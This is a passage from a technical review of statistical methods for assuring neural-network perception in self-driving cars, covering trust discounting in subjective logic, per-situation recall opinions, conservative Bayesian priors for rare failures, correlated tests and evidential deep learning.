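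The loss is so large because *u* was tiny to begin with. An uncertainty of 0.004 stands for 480 observations, and adding less than 0.009 to it triples it. If *n* is the original number of observations, the number left after discounting is

*W* · *t* · *n* ÷ (*W* + (1 − *t*) · *n*)

As *n* grows, this approaches a ceiling of *W* · *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). With *t* = 0.9 and *W* = 2, the ceiling is 18. A developer with 90% coverage could test the network on a million more pictures of the same conditions, and the opinion would still stand for no more than 18 observations. The calibration check also has a ceiling, because if a much larger test produced the same average squared error, the opinion could stand for at most about 445 observations, fewer than the 480 signs in the original test.

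This is hard to accept as a description of what the developers know. They observed 480 signs, and nothing in the calibration check shows that 325 of those observations were mistaken or redundant. Part of the discount also double-counts the uncertainty from having few construction signs, because the same 480 pictures give both the recall opinion and the calibration opinion an uncertainty of 2 ÷ 482.

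The method also gives developers an incentive not to measure calibration. Until someone measures it, the method applies no discount for it, which amounts to complete trust, and even a favourable measurement makes the opinion much weaker. Using the operator consistently would require a completely uncertain opinion about every unchecked property, but a single such opinion in the chain would wipe out all the evidence about recall. Developers therefore have to decide which doubts to include, and each one they leave out makes the result look better. Herd and Burton acknowledge that their set of metrics is incomplete and that a realistic one would be much larger.

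### Is poor calibration a reason to distrust recall?

Herd and Burton argue for the calibration discount on the grounds that poor calibration may cause misclassifications, which would make the counts of hits and misses wrong. But the counts do not depend on the scores being accurate, because a tester needs only the highest-scoring class and the correct label to count a hit. If a network gives a construction sign a score of 0.6 when 0.95 would have been justified, the sign still counts as a hit.

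Temperature scaling shows the problem. It changes the scores but not their order, so the network gives the same answer to every picture and its recall is still 470 out of 480. Suppose the rescaling flattens the scores enough to raise the Brier score from 0.004 to 0.05. By Herd and Burton's formulas, the recall opinion would then stand for about 33 observations instead of 155, even though nothing relevant to recall had changed.

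The Brier score is also a poor measure of calibration when every picture shows a construction sign. Calibration concerns how often a score turns out to be right, so measuring it requires some pictures without a construction sign. A network that gave every picture a score of 1 for "construction sign" would have a perfect Brier score and perfect recall on these 480 pictures, so it would pass a check that ought to expose this behaviour. Even on a mixed test set, the Brier score combines calibration with how predictable the outcomes are. For example, someone who assigns a probability of 0.5 to every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25.

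If the score covers only construction signs, each missed sign counts twice, as a failure in the recall opinion and as a large error in the calibration opinion. When the network misses a construction sign, some other class has a higher score, so the score for "construction sign" is at most 0.5 and the squared error is at least 0.25. Ten misses contribute at least 2.5, which is more than the 2.148 reported for all 480 pictures, so the published total must come from a somewhat different calculation. If the network was very confident in its ten mistakes, the total would be close to 10, and the discounted opinion would represent only about 67 observations.

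Poor calibration is mostly a fault in the scores attached to single outputs. It matters if the car uses those scores while driving, for example by slowing down when the score for the best answer is low. If the car acts on a detection only when its score exceeds some threshold, testers can count hits and misses with that threshold in place, and the resulting recall already includes the effect of poor calibration. The best argument for the discount is probably that overconfident scores might be a symptom of a network that has fitted its training data too closely and will do worse on the road. Testing the network in new conditions would be a better way to examine that hypothesis.

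### What a gap in coverage means

Coverage is more closely related to recall, because the count gives little evidence about conditions missing from the test set. But the trust-discounting formula treats the whole count as possibly unreliable, even though a test set with 90% coverage may be entirely sound for the conditions it contains.

Suppose 10% of the signs that the car will encounter appear in the missing conditions. Even if the network missed all of them, its overall recall would be 0.9 times its recall in the tested conditions, or 0.87 using the lower bound of 0.962. The discounted opinion has a lower bound of 0.77, which is more cautious than necessary in this case. But coverage counts combinations of conditions without regard to how common they are. If the missing 10% of combinations account for 40% of the signs on the car's routes, the worst-case recall is 0.58, and the discounted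 bound is not cautious enough.

Taking the comparison with a witness literally gives another answer. Trust in the recall count is about 0.89 after both discounts, which would mean a 0.89 probability that the count is sound and a 0.11 probability that it is worthless, in which case recall could be anything from 0 to 1. The resulting distribution has a tall peak near 0.98 and a long, flat tail, and its 95% interval starts at about 0.23. The Beta distribution that subjective logic assigns to the discounted opinion has nearly the same mean but a much thinner tail, because it represents having seen 16 pictures rather than an 11% chance that the whole test was useless.

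The result also depends on how testers define coverage. If they require all 960 combinations of driving conditions, the 480 pictures could cover at most half, and the discount leaves the equivalent of about two observations. If they only require every pair of values to appear, the same pictures could cover all 167 pairs (setting aside the physically impossible ones). The discount for coverage would then disappear, leaving 155 observations.

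Whether it disappears completely depends on the prior weight, *W*. Herd and Burton include *W* in the coverage formula but call this debatable. With *W* = 2, the belief in complete coverage of 167 pairs is 167 ÷ 169, which cuts the 155 observations to 80. Leaving *W* out seems better here, because the prior weight accounts for the uncertainty of a sample, and a tester who checks all 167 pairs isn't sampling.

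A more natural approach is to leave the count for the tested conditions unchanged and form a separate opinion about recall in the untested ones. The uncertainty then applies only to the untested conditions, so an engineer can see which pictures to collect next.

### When distrust raises the probability

Because discounting shrinks disbelief as well as belief, it weakens bad news too. Substituting the discounted masses into the formula for the projected probability gives

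*P* = *t* · *P*ᴬ + (1 − *t*) · *a*

where *P*ᴬ is the projected probability before discounting. Distrust therefore moves the probability towards the base rate *a*, from whichever side it starts. For a network that finds 120 signs and misses 360, the projected probability of finding the next one is 0.25. With a base rate of 0.5 and a trust of 0.9 in the test, it rises to 0.28. With no trust at all it is 0.5, so a worthless test would leave this network looking twice as good as a sound one.

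When the requirement is strict, doubts about the test can raise the probability of a claim about a good network, just as they can for a network with a recall of 25%. Suppose a safety case claims that recall is at least 99%, and the network missed ten of the 480 signs in the test. According to Beta(471, 11), the probability that the claim is true is about 1%. Discounting the results for calibration and 90% coverage raises this to about 7%, because the distribution becomes wider and more of it lies above 99%. Someone who looked only at the probability would think the claim had become more credible, although all that changed was the amount of doubt about the test.

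*Certus* (2025), which presents a language for calculating confidence in safety cases, requires that a *defeater* (a reason to doubt a claim) lower confidence in the claim it is attached to. Trust discounting meets this requirement if confidence means belief, which discounting can only lower. It can fail if confidence means the projected probability or the probability that recall exceeds a threshold. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) develops alternative discounting operators from the opinion triangle and requires that the belief in the result not exceed the belief in the source. The projected probability can still rise under this condition.

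Setting the base rate to zero largely solves the problem, because discounting then cannot raise the projected probability. The probability that recall is at least 99% stays below 1% before and after the discounts. Developers who use trust discounting with a base rate of 0.5 should at least report the lower bound of the interval next to the probability. The lower bound in the traffic-sign example falls with each discount, as it should.

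### Later work and the missing test

Herd and Burton caution that the discounted distributions quantify "subjective trust", and that further empirical work is needed to show how well they capture the actual statistical uncertainty in the recall measurement. They also note that discounting suits only evidence that increases uncertainty. For evidence that strengthens a result, such as a good robustness test, they propose to study fusion.

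Herd and colleagues' next paper, *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, handles doubts about the conditions of use differently. They start from the safety contract and form three opinions: one about whether its assumptions hold, one about the guarantee if they do, and one about the guarantee if they don't. *Conditional deduction* combines the three, weighting the two about the guarantee by the opinion about the assumptions. In their example, experts judge the assumptions "very likely true with high confidence", which becomes the opinion (0.874, 0.051, 0.075), and nothing is known about what happens when the assumptions fail. The lower bound for the guarantee is 0.896, compared with 0.964 for recall alone.

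This fits a gap in coverage better than discounting does, because the recall count keeps its full weight in the conditions where it applies. But the result still depends strongly on the base rate. The projected probability of the guarantee is 0.98, as high as the projected recall, despite the doubts about the assumptions. An ordinary weighted average of the projected probabilities gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or about 0.94. The published opinion implies a base rate of about 0.98 for the guarantee, even though the input opinions had base rates of 0.5.

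The same paper keeps trust discounting as a way to express doubts about evidence, and the group has since added other tools. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*, introduced operators with which one opinion can challenge another, including the one that Herd and Heinemann use to penalize violations. That operator leaves uncertainty unchanged, so a challenge cannot make a bad result look better. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, mark each assumption as used once it has weakened a claim, so that a safety case does not discount for the same doubt again further up. Herd and Heinemann's traffic cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts give an uncertainty of only 0.0008, and Herd and Heinemann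 directly add more uncertainty to allow for doubts about dataset quality. They mention trust discounting as a possible way to represent uncertainty about priors or the choice of model, but leave it out of scope.

A direct test of discounting would need a network whose recall in operation is known. Researchers could draw many small test sets from a large labelled collection, leave out some driving conditions, and count how often the discounted interval contains the recall measured on the full collection. Herd and colleagues did something similar in *CUBICS* for opinions based on counts alone. They simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, each with a failure rate set in advance. The projected probabilities converged on the true values. However, the simulation recorded every outcome under the correct conditions and involved no discounting, so the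 question Herd and Burton left open in 2024 still needs a separate experiment.

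## Separate situations, rare failures and cautious priors

The opinions so far are based on treating a test as a series of independent trials with the same failure probability. A neural network's outputs fit this description badly. A detector misses more in fog than in sunshine, so its failure probability isn't constant. Its failures also come in runs, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one camera frame usually still hides them in the next. *TRIM* (2026) presents a monitor that uses the internal activity of an object detector to estimate whether the detector is missing something. The monitor predicted misses equally well in the current frame and the next, and only slightly less well up to 1.5 seconds ahead. If frames were independent trials, the detector's current activity would not help predict later misses.

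The failures that matter most are rare. A test may contain none of them, and its result then depends heavily on what the developers assumed beforehand.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, assume a constant failure rate and independent miles as a first approximation, though they acknowledge that both assumptions may be unrealistic for self-driving cars. One of their reasons is that a simple backup system, which can stop the car, may keep the overall accident rate steady while the neural networks change. This supports using their statistical model for a whole vehicle, but not for a network by itself.

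### One opinion for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd and colleagues, August 2026) replaces the single failure rate with a separate opinion for each situation. Developers first choose features of the operational design domain, such as rain, wind and time of day. Each combination of feature values is a situation, so three features with two values each give eight situations. Successes and failures count only towards the situation in which they occurred. Within each situation, the method still assumes a constant failure rate and independent trials. These assumptions are more plausible for a single situation than for the whole domain, although failures may still cluster, for example around people in dark clothing at night.

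When it is uncertain which situation the car is in during operation, the method divides each observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If rain has a probability of 0.8 and dry weather 0.2, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the opinion for rain and 0.2 to the opinion for dry weather.

Herd and colleagues combine the opinions for each situation into a single figure using conditional deduction, which weights each opinion by how often its situation occurs. Developers can use the frequencies they expect on the road instead of those in the test set. In the earlier example of signs missed on rainy nights, this would correct the miss rate from 2% to 4% without new tests.

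Herd and colleagues tried the method on YOLOv12, an object detector they trained on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 labelled driving pictures. They counted how many of the people in the validation pictures the detector found. The table shows the pooled result and the results for three of the situations. The 95% intervals were calculated for this report from the counts.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Projected recall | *u* | 95% interval |
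|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 | 0.64 to 0.66 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 | 0.53 to 0.63 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.10 to 0.44 |

The pooled figure looks precise, but it hides the fact that the detector missed 17 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Even the upper end of the interval for recall in this situation, 0.44, is far below the recall on clear days, so the detector itself probably needs improvement. Herd and colleagues instead place the situation among those where recall appears adequate and only the uncertainty is too high, for which the remedy is to collect more data or exclude the situation from use. The main reason to doubt that the detector needs improvement is that the 22 people may come from only a few pictures, in which case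 they are not independent trials and the interval is too narrow.

### The uncertainty of the combined opinion

The combined opinion for people has the same projected recall as the pooled opinion, 0.653, but 21 times the uncertainty (0.00174 instead of 0.00008). For bicycles, cars and trucks, the ratio is between 15 and 25. Herd and colleagues attribute the difference to scarce data in some situations and to uncertainty about how often each situation occurs. They consider the pooled opinion potentially overconfident.

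A simpler reason for much of the difference is probably that each situation's opinion has its own prior weight of 2. Suppose there are 15 situations with 1,000 observations each. Each opinion has an uncertainty of 2 ÷ 1,002, so the average uncertainty is about 0.002. Pooling the 15,000 observations gives an uncertainty of 2 ÷ 15,002, which is about 15 times smaller. When the frequencies of the situations are well established, conditional deduction amounts to taking the average weighted by those frequencies. Dividing the data more finely therefore increases the combined uncertainty, even if the detector performs equally well in every situation.

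By the usual mapping, the combined opinion corresponds to about 1,150 observations, although the detector was tested on 24,650 people. If the same test set supplies both the recall in each situation and the frequencies, an ordinary Bayesian calculation of overall recall gives almost exactly the pooled distribution. The 21-fold increase is therefore a poor measure of how wrong the pooled recall might be. The better argument against pooling is that it hides the detector's recall in foggy conditions and gives the wrong overall recall for a region with different weather.

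### Priors, wrong labels and single observations

Herd and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the base rate. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 changed the projected recall on clear days by only 0.0004. In fog at dawn or dusk, the projected recall rose from 0.217 to 0.283, or about 7 percentage points. In the text, they give the shift as roughly 3%, which is about the change from the default base rate of 0.5 to either extreme.

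They then simulated faulty weather labels by moving up to half of the clear-day evidence into a harder situation. This raised the estimated recall there, most visibly in fog, which had little other evidence. Herd and colleagues conclude that wrong labels mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false precision, because the uncertainty grows with the share of wrongly labelled evidence. But under their formula, a situation's uncertainty can only fall as it gains observations. Moving just 1% of the clear-day evidence into fog, the most dangerous situation, would raise its projected recall from 0.25 to 0.51 and reduce *u* from 0.083 to 0.030, making it look safer and better tested than it is.

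Dividing uncertain observations has the same weakness. If the car's weather estimate leaves a 1% chance of fog on every clear day, the opinion for fog gains the same misleading evidence, even though the estimate is nearly always right. Developers could protect the opinions for rare situations by counting an observation only when the situation is practically certain, but this would discard some data.

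The method handles a single observation more sensibly. The test set contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it, so the measured recall is zero. The opinion, however, has a disbelief of 0.33, an uncertainty of 0.67 and a projected recall of 0.33. The projected recall comes entirely from the base rate, as the large uncertainty shows.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

A recall of 65% leaves thousands of failures to count. Safety requirements for a complete function are much stricter, and a successful test may then contain no failures at all. Suppose developers want to be 95% confident that a network fails less than once in 10,000 trials. The default opinion, with *W* = 2 and a base rate of 0.5, corresponds to a flat prior over the failure rate. After *n* trials without a failure, the probability that the failure rate exceeds a bound *p* is

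(1 − *p*)^(*n* + 1)

With *p* = 1 in 10,000, this falls to 5% after about 30,000 trials. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed is 3 divided by *p*. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000. Running 30,000 trials in each of the 960 combinations of driving conditions that Herd and Burton described would take almost 29 million trials. A strict requirement therefore limits how many situations developers can test separately.

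The numbers are far larger for fatal accidents. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes deaths at no higher a rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A widely cited RAND study reached this figure with classical statistics, and a flat prior gives the same answer to within one mile.

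The flat prior is a strange description of a network that developers are about to put into a car. It gives a 50% chance that the network fails more than half the time, and only a one in 10,000 chance that it meets the requirement. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that this pessimism does not make the prior cautious. They kept only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to a failure rate below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. They then searched all priors that agree with these three probabilities for the one least favourable to the software.

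The claim in their example is that the software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks without failure. Under the flat prior, 4,602 failure-free tests are enough to support this claim. The least favourable prior requires 46,861, about ten times as many. Their formulas imply that this prior places 99.99% of its weight on a failure rate of about 1 in 4,200. The flat prior spreads the same weight over all the higher rates, so most of it falls on rates such as 10% or 50%, which a few dozen successes rule out. Software that is only slightly too unreliable is much harder to detect, and the flat prior gives this possibility hardly any weight.

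### Assuming the least favourable prior

This approach is called *conservative Bayesian inference*. An assessor states a few beliefs about the failure rate that the evidence can justify. Of all the priors consistent with those beliefs, the calculation then uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. The assessor doesn't have to choose a complete distribution, and unjustified assumptions can't make the result look better.

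Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. The claim is that the car's death rate is below *p*, the rate for human drivers. The assessor starts with a prior confidence *θ* that the car meets an engineering goal *ε*, a death rate one hundredth of *p*. The assessor also states that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre or an engine can always fail.

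If nobody dies during the test, the least favourable prior has two points. It places the probability *θ* exactly at the goal, as if the car had only just met it. The remaining 1 − *θ* goes to a rate barely above *p*, because a car that narrowly misses the requirement is the hardest unsafe car to expose. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* ÷ (*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*)

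In odds, a prior confidence of 90% that the car is safe enough is 9 to 1, and 95% confidence is 19 to 1. The test therefore has to multiply the odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. With a prior confidence of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, it has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

The table compares these results with those from the flat prior. The last column is a new calculation with the same formula, for a network that must fail less than once in 10,000 trials and whose developers aimed for one failure in a million.

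| Prior | Miles without a death | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (the default opinion) | 275 million | 30,000 |
| Least favourable, *θ* = 0.9 | 69 million | 7,500 |
| Least favourable, *θ* = 0.1 | 476 million | 52,000 |

Despite its name, the conservative method requires fewer tests than the flat prior when *θ* is above about 0.5. Its assumptions are conservative only about what the assessor left unspecified, and the stated beliefs are used unchanged. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a confidence of 90% could come from a simple backup system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Developers would struggle to defend such a high figure for a neural network alone.

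No number of test miles can support a claim stricter than the stated goal *ε*, because the assessor gave no reason to believe that the car is better than that.

The least favourable prior also depends on the claim. The prior that is least favourable for "the death rate is below *p*" differs from the one for the expected death rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that substituting either for the other makes the result too optimistic. A safety case therefore cannot use one cautious prior for every claim.

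### Failures and incomplete logs

A single failure can make the conservative method much stricter than the flat prior, even when the assessor starts with 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim of fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles after a test with one death. The flat prior requires 1.15 billion miles and the conservative method 3.88 billion. After a death, the least favourable prior moves the weight *θ* from the engineering goal to the lowest possible death rate, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A car that safe would be very unlikely to kill anyone during the test, so the death is strong evidence against the car being safe. The result now depends on the assumed lowest rate, which had no effect when there were no deaths.

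The level of detail in the test log also matters after a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by overlooking a danger, and some logs don't record which kind of failure occurred. If there are no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. In their example, however, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who takes the kind of failure into account then needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times more than an assessor who only counts failures. Nobody could run either test, but the example shows that a less detailed log can lead to a weaker requirement.

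The requirement can even become infinite if the assessor sets a lowest possible rate for failures overall but not for each kind. Under the least favourable prior, the kind of mistake that occurred can then be impossible for a sufficiently reliable monitor, so a single such mistake implies that the monitor is not sufficiently reliable. This seems an unreasonable conclusion about a real monitor, but it shows that an assessor who leaves a belief unstated has to accept the worst consequences of doing so.

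Developers could exploit this by keeping poor logs. To prevent this, the 2026 paper proposes calculating the confidence for every possible way of sorting the failures into kinds and reporting the lowest result.

### Reusing tests after a change

Developers regularly retrain networks and introduce cars in new cities, and either change can alter the failure rate. Restarting the count from zero would discard most of the evidence, but keeping all of it assumes that nothing important changed. Zhao and colleagues add to the calculation a degree of confidence that the new version, or the car in the new city, is no worse than before.

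Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to establish the claim at *θ* = 0.9. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. With 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and with 80% about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the old version's 69 million because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the engineering goal, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse than the old.

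A very long record for the old version can increase the requirement for the new one. A longer record makes it more likely that the old version was exceptionally safe and that the new version is worse. The least favourable prior gives this possibility as much weight as the stated beliefs allow.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the idea to a change of season. It combines evidence from autumn and winter with new evidence, weighted separately, to support a claim about spring and summer. The belief that spring is no more dangerous than winter needs its own justification, since brighter weather may bring more cyclists and pedestrians onto the road.

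### When tests may be correlated

All these calculations assume independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces this assumption with a model that has two unknowns, the probability that a trial fails and the probability that a trial fails if the previous one failed. If the two are equal, the trials are independent, and if the second is higher, failures come in runs. The assessor gives each case a prior probability.

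In their main result, an assessor starts out 75% confident that software fails at most once in 100,000 trials and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. As the software completes more trials without failing, the assessor's confidence in that claim first rises and then, surprisingly, falls.

The cause is the possibility of perfect correlation, where every trial has the same outcome. Software with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, because the first outcome determines the rest. If trials are independent, even software with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests and less than a 0.01% chance of passing a million. A long enough run of successes therefore favours perfect correlation, however unlikely it seemed at first.

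In one example, 100,000 failure-free tests give 99% confidence in a failure probability below 0.000047 if the assessor is sure that the tests are independent. With a prior probability of 0.35% for positive correlation, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. The decline doesn't occur if the software might be completely free of faults, since faultless software also passes every test. Salako and Zhao consider faultless software plausible for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear reactor, but not for the machine learning in a self-driving car.

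Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption. The detector in *TRIM* can be expected to fail for seconds at a time, and developers can reduce the effect of these runs of failures by testing on separate journeys instead of consecutive frames. But some causes of correlation affect a whole test. For example, the test pictures may all be easy, or a fault in the labelling software may hide every failure. More tests of the same kind cannot reveal either problem. Salako and Zhao conclude that an assessor needs other evidence against these possibilities, such as an independent check of the labels. A few failures can also help, because a test with both successes and failures rules out perfect correlation.

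### When each approach is the safer choice

Opinions from counts are suitable when a test contains many failures and the claim is moderate, as with the person detector's recall. With 4,242 observations on clear days, the prior hardly matters, and the greatest danger is that good average recall hides poor recall in one situation. Keeping the situations separate protects against this if the condition labels are reliable.

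When the claim is strict and there are few or no failures, the prior can matter more than the data. The least favourable prior is the safer choice if independent evidence supports the beliefs behind it. If the assessor merely hopes that the network meets its goal, the flat prior is more cautious, because entering that hope as 90% confidence reduces the required number of tests from 30,000 to 7,500. A simple precaution is to calculate the number of tests required under each prior and use the larger. Neither prior accounts for correlation between tests, so the assessor has to vary the assumption of independence separately.

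An assessor could also combine the two approaches by applying the least favourable prior within each of a few important situations, since a strict claim about night-time driving needs evidence from driving at night. The result could enter a larger argument as an opinion about the claim itself, but not as an opinion based on counts, because the least favourable prior puts all its weight on two points and no Beta distribution does that. If confidence in the claim is at least 95% under every prior that the assessor's beliefs allow, and almost 100% under some, a natural choice is a belief of 0.95, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.05.

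## Evidential deep learning: networks that output their own evidence

An opinion based on test results is the same for every image, so it doesn't help in deciding whether to trust the car's classification of the sign it has just seen. Evidential deep learning trains a network to output a separate opinion for each input. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) introduced it in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* as a small change to an ordinary classifier.

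### From network outputs to an opinion

A classifier for *K* classes normally passes its *K* raw outputs through the softmax function. Sensoy and colleagues replace softmax with a function that never returns a negative number, such as the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The result for class *k* is its evidence *eₖ*. The opinion then follows from the mapping for multinomial opinions, with a prior weight of *K* and equal base rates:

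*αₖ* = *eₖ* + 1

*S* = sum of all *αₖ*

*bₖ* = *eₖ* ÷ *S*

*u* = *K* ÷ *S*

The probability of class *k* is the mean of the matching Dirichlet distribution, *αₖ* ÷ *S*.

The table gives invented outputs for a network that distinguishes speed limits of 30, 50 and 80. In the second image, dirt covers part of the first digit. The third shows an advertising poster, which is unlike anything in the training data.

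| Image | Evidence for 30, 50, 80 | *S* | Beliefs | *u* | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 30 sign | 57, 0, 0 | 60 | 0.95, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Dirty sign | 28, 1, 28 | 60 | 0.47, 0.02, 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.48, 0.03, 0.48 |
| Poster | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 |

Neither the dirty sign nor the poster has a clear winner. The network outputs plenty of conflicting evidence for the dirty sign and hardly any evidence for the poster. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual names, *dissonance* for conflict and *vacuity* for a lack of evidence, which *u* measures. A car could respond to the dirty sign by keeping to the lower limit, and it could ignore the poster.

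### Evidence that nobody observed

These formulas also turn test results into opinions, but test results are counts of observations. The 470 hits in Herd and Burton's test were photographs that the network classified correctly, as anyone could check against the labels. The network computed the 57 units of evidence for the clean sign from one photograph, so they are not a count of anything observed.

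A developer can easily change such a number without learning anything new, which is not possible with test counts. If the developer multiplies all the weights and biases in the last layer of a ReLU network by ten, its answer for each image stays the same, but the evidence for the clean sign rises from 57 to 570 and *u* falls from 0.05 to 0.005.

The evidence also comes from the model under assessment, so a fault that causes a wrong answer may give that answer high evidence. A safety case should therefore not add a network's evidence to its test counts. Developers can instead count how often the network is right when *u* is below some threshold, and use those counts to form an ordinary opinion about how well the threshold works.

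### What the training loss rewards

Training images come with a correct class but not with a correct amount of evidence. The network has to learn how much evidence to output from a *loss*, a number that training tries to make small. For one image, the loss is

sum of (*yₖ* − *pₖ*)² + sum of *pₖ*(1 − *pₖ*) ÷ (*S* + 1) + *λ* · penalty

Here *yₖ* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *pₖ* is the probability *αₖ* ÷ *S*. The first sum is small when the probabilities match the label. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as the total evidence grows. Together they equal the expected squared error of class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on logarithms, but found that they produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results.

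The penalty discourages evidence for wrong classes. It sets the evidence for the correct class to zero and measures how far the resulting Dirichlet distribution is from a flat one, using the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The penalty's weight *λ* rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, because a full penalty from the start could drive the evidence for difficult images to zero before the network had learned to classify them.

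For the clean sign, the first two terms add up to only 0.003 and the penalty is zero. If the correct label of the dirty sign is 30, the first two terms add up to 0.51, but the penalty for the evidence on 50 and 80 is 3.7. Suppose the training data contain many such dirty signs, half labelled 30 and half labelled 80. With *λ* = 1, the average loss is lowest when the network outputs evidence of about 0.25 for each of the two classes, which gives a *u* of 0.86. The large penalty therefore trains the network to treat the dirty sign much like the poster, even though an opinion could represent the difference between them. Sensoy and colleagues wanted the evidence to shrink to zero for images the network cannot classify correctly, but as a result *u* also reflects ambiguity.

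The opposite happens with clear images. The penalty ignores evidence for the correct class, so the loss keeps falling however large that evidence grows. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, argue that this tends to inflate the network's internal values until even random noise can produce a lot of evidence.

### Early results and later tests

In 2018 Sensoy and colleagues compared their evidential network with an ordinary softmax network and five methods that estimate uncertainty, all using LeNet, a small image classifier. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the evidential network was 99.3% accurate, and the others ranged from 99.1% to 99.5%. On five of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it reached 83%, compared with 76% for the softmax network and 84% for the best alternatives.

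They then tested the digit networks on images of letters, and the photograph networks on the five categories left out of training. The evidential networks spread their probabilities more evenly than the others, as they should when no available answer is right. They also gradually rotated an image of the digit 1. The softmax network classified it as a 2 and later as a 5, with high scores, whereas the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

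The comparison on unfamiliar images used *entropy*, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, instead of *u*, so that all the methods were treated alike. It therefore provided little evidence about *u*. A network can also have high entropy on unfamiliar images simply because it is unsure about everything.

Later tests were much less favourable. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, found that an evidential network with ReLU reached only 36% accuracy on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, almost 40 percentage points below a softmax network. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, trained the original method four times on each of three datasets. Its average accuracy was 92% on MNIST and 75% on CIFAR-10, where their own variant reached 95%. On telescope data with two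 classes, galaxies and quasars, it averaged 50%, no better than chance.

The four runs on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which suggests that training sometimes fails badly. Carlotti and colleagues also measured how well the CIFAR-10 networks distinguished familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. The original method scored 0.75 and their variant 0.97.

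### Other sources of evidence

Several related methods also output a second-order distribution but determine the amount of evidence differently. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, observe that ordinary softmax training leaves the total evidence undetermined. One can treat the exponentials of a softmax network's raw outputs as Dirichlet parameters, but multiplying them all by the same number changes neither the probabilities nor the loss.

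Their *prior networks* therefore receive explicit targets. The target for familiar images is a narrow Dirichlet distribution centred on the correct class, and the target for a second, dissimilar set of images is a flat Dirichlet distribution. The developers choose how narrow the first target is, so the amount of evidence for familiar images is a setting rather than something the network learns. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, prior networks detected unfamiliar images and wrong answers better than earlier methods.

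The second set of images is the main weakness. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, object that developers seldom have such images and that no finite set can represent everything a network might encounter. They also found that without suitable examples in training, these networks became more confident on inputs farther from the training data. If developers train a prior network with clothing images as the unfamiliar set, a test on more clothing images is weak evidence of how it will respond to a poster. However, *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of these methods, lists some prior networks that train on familiar data alone.

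Charpentier and colleagues' own *posterior network* ties the evidence to the training data. One part of it turns each image into a short list of numbers, which is a point in a *latent space*. Another part estimates, for each class, how densely the training images lie around that point. The evidence is

*eₖ* = (number of training images of class *k*) × (density of class *k* at the point)

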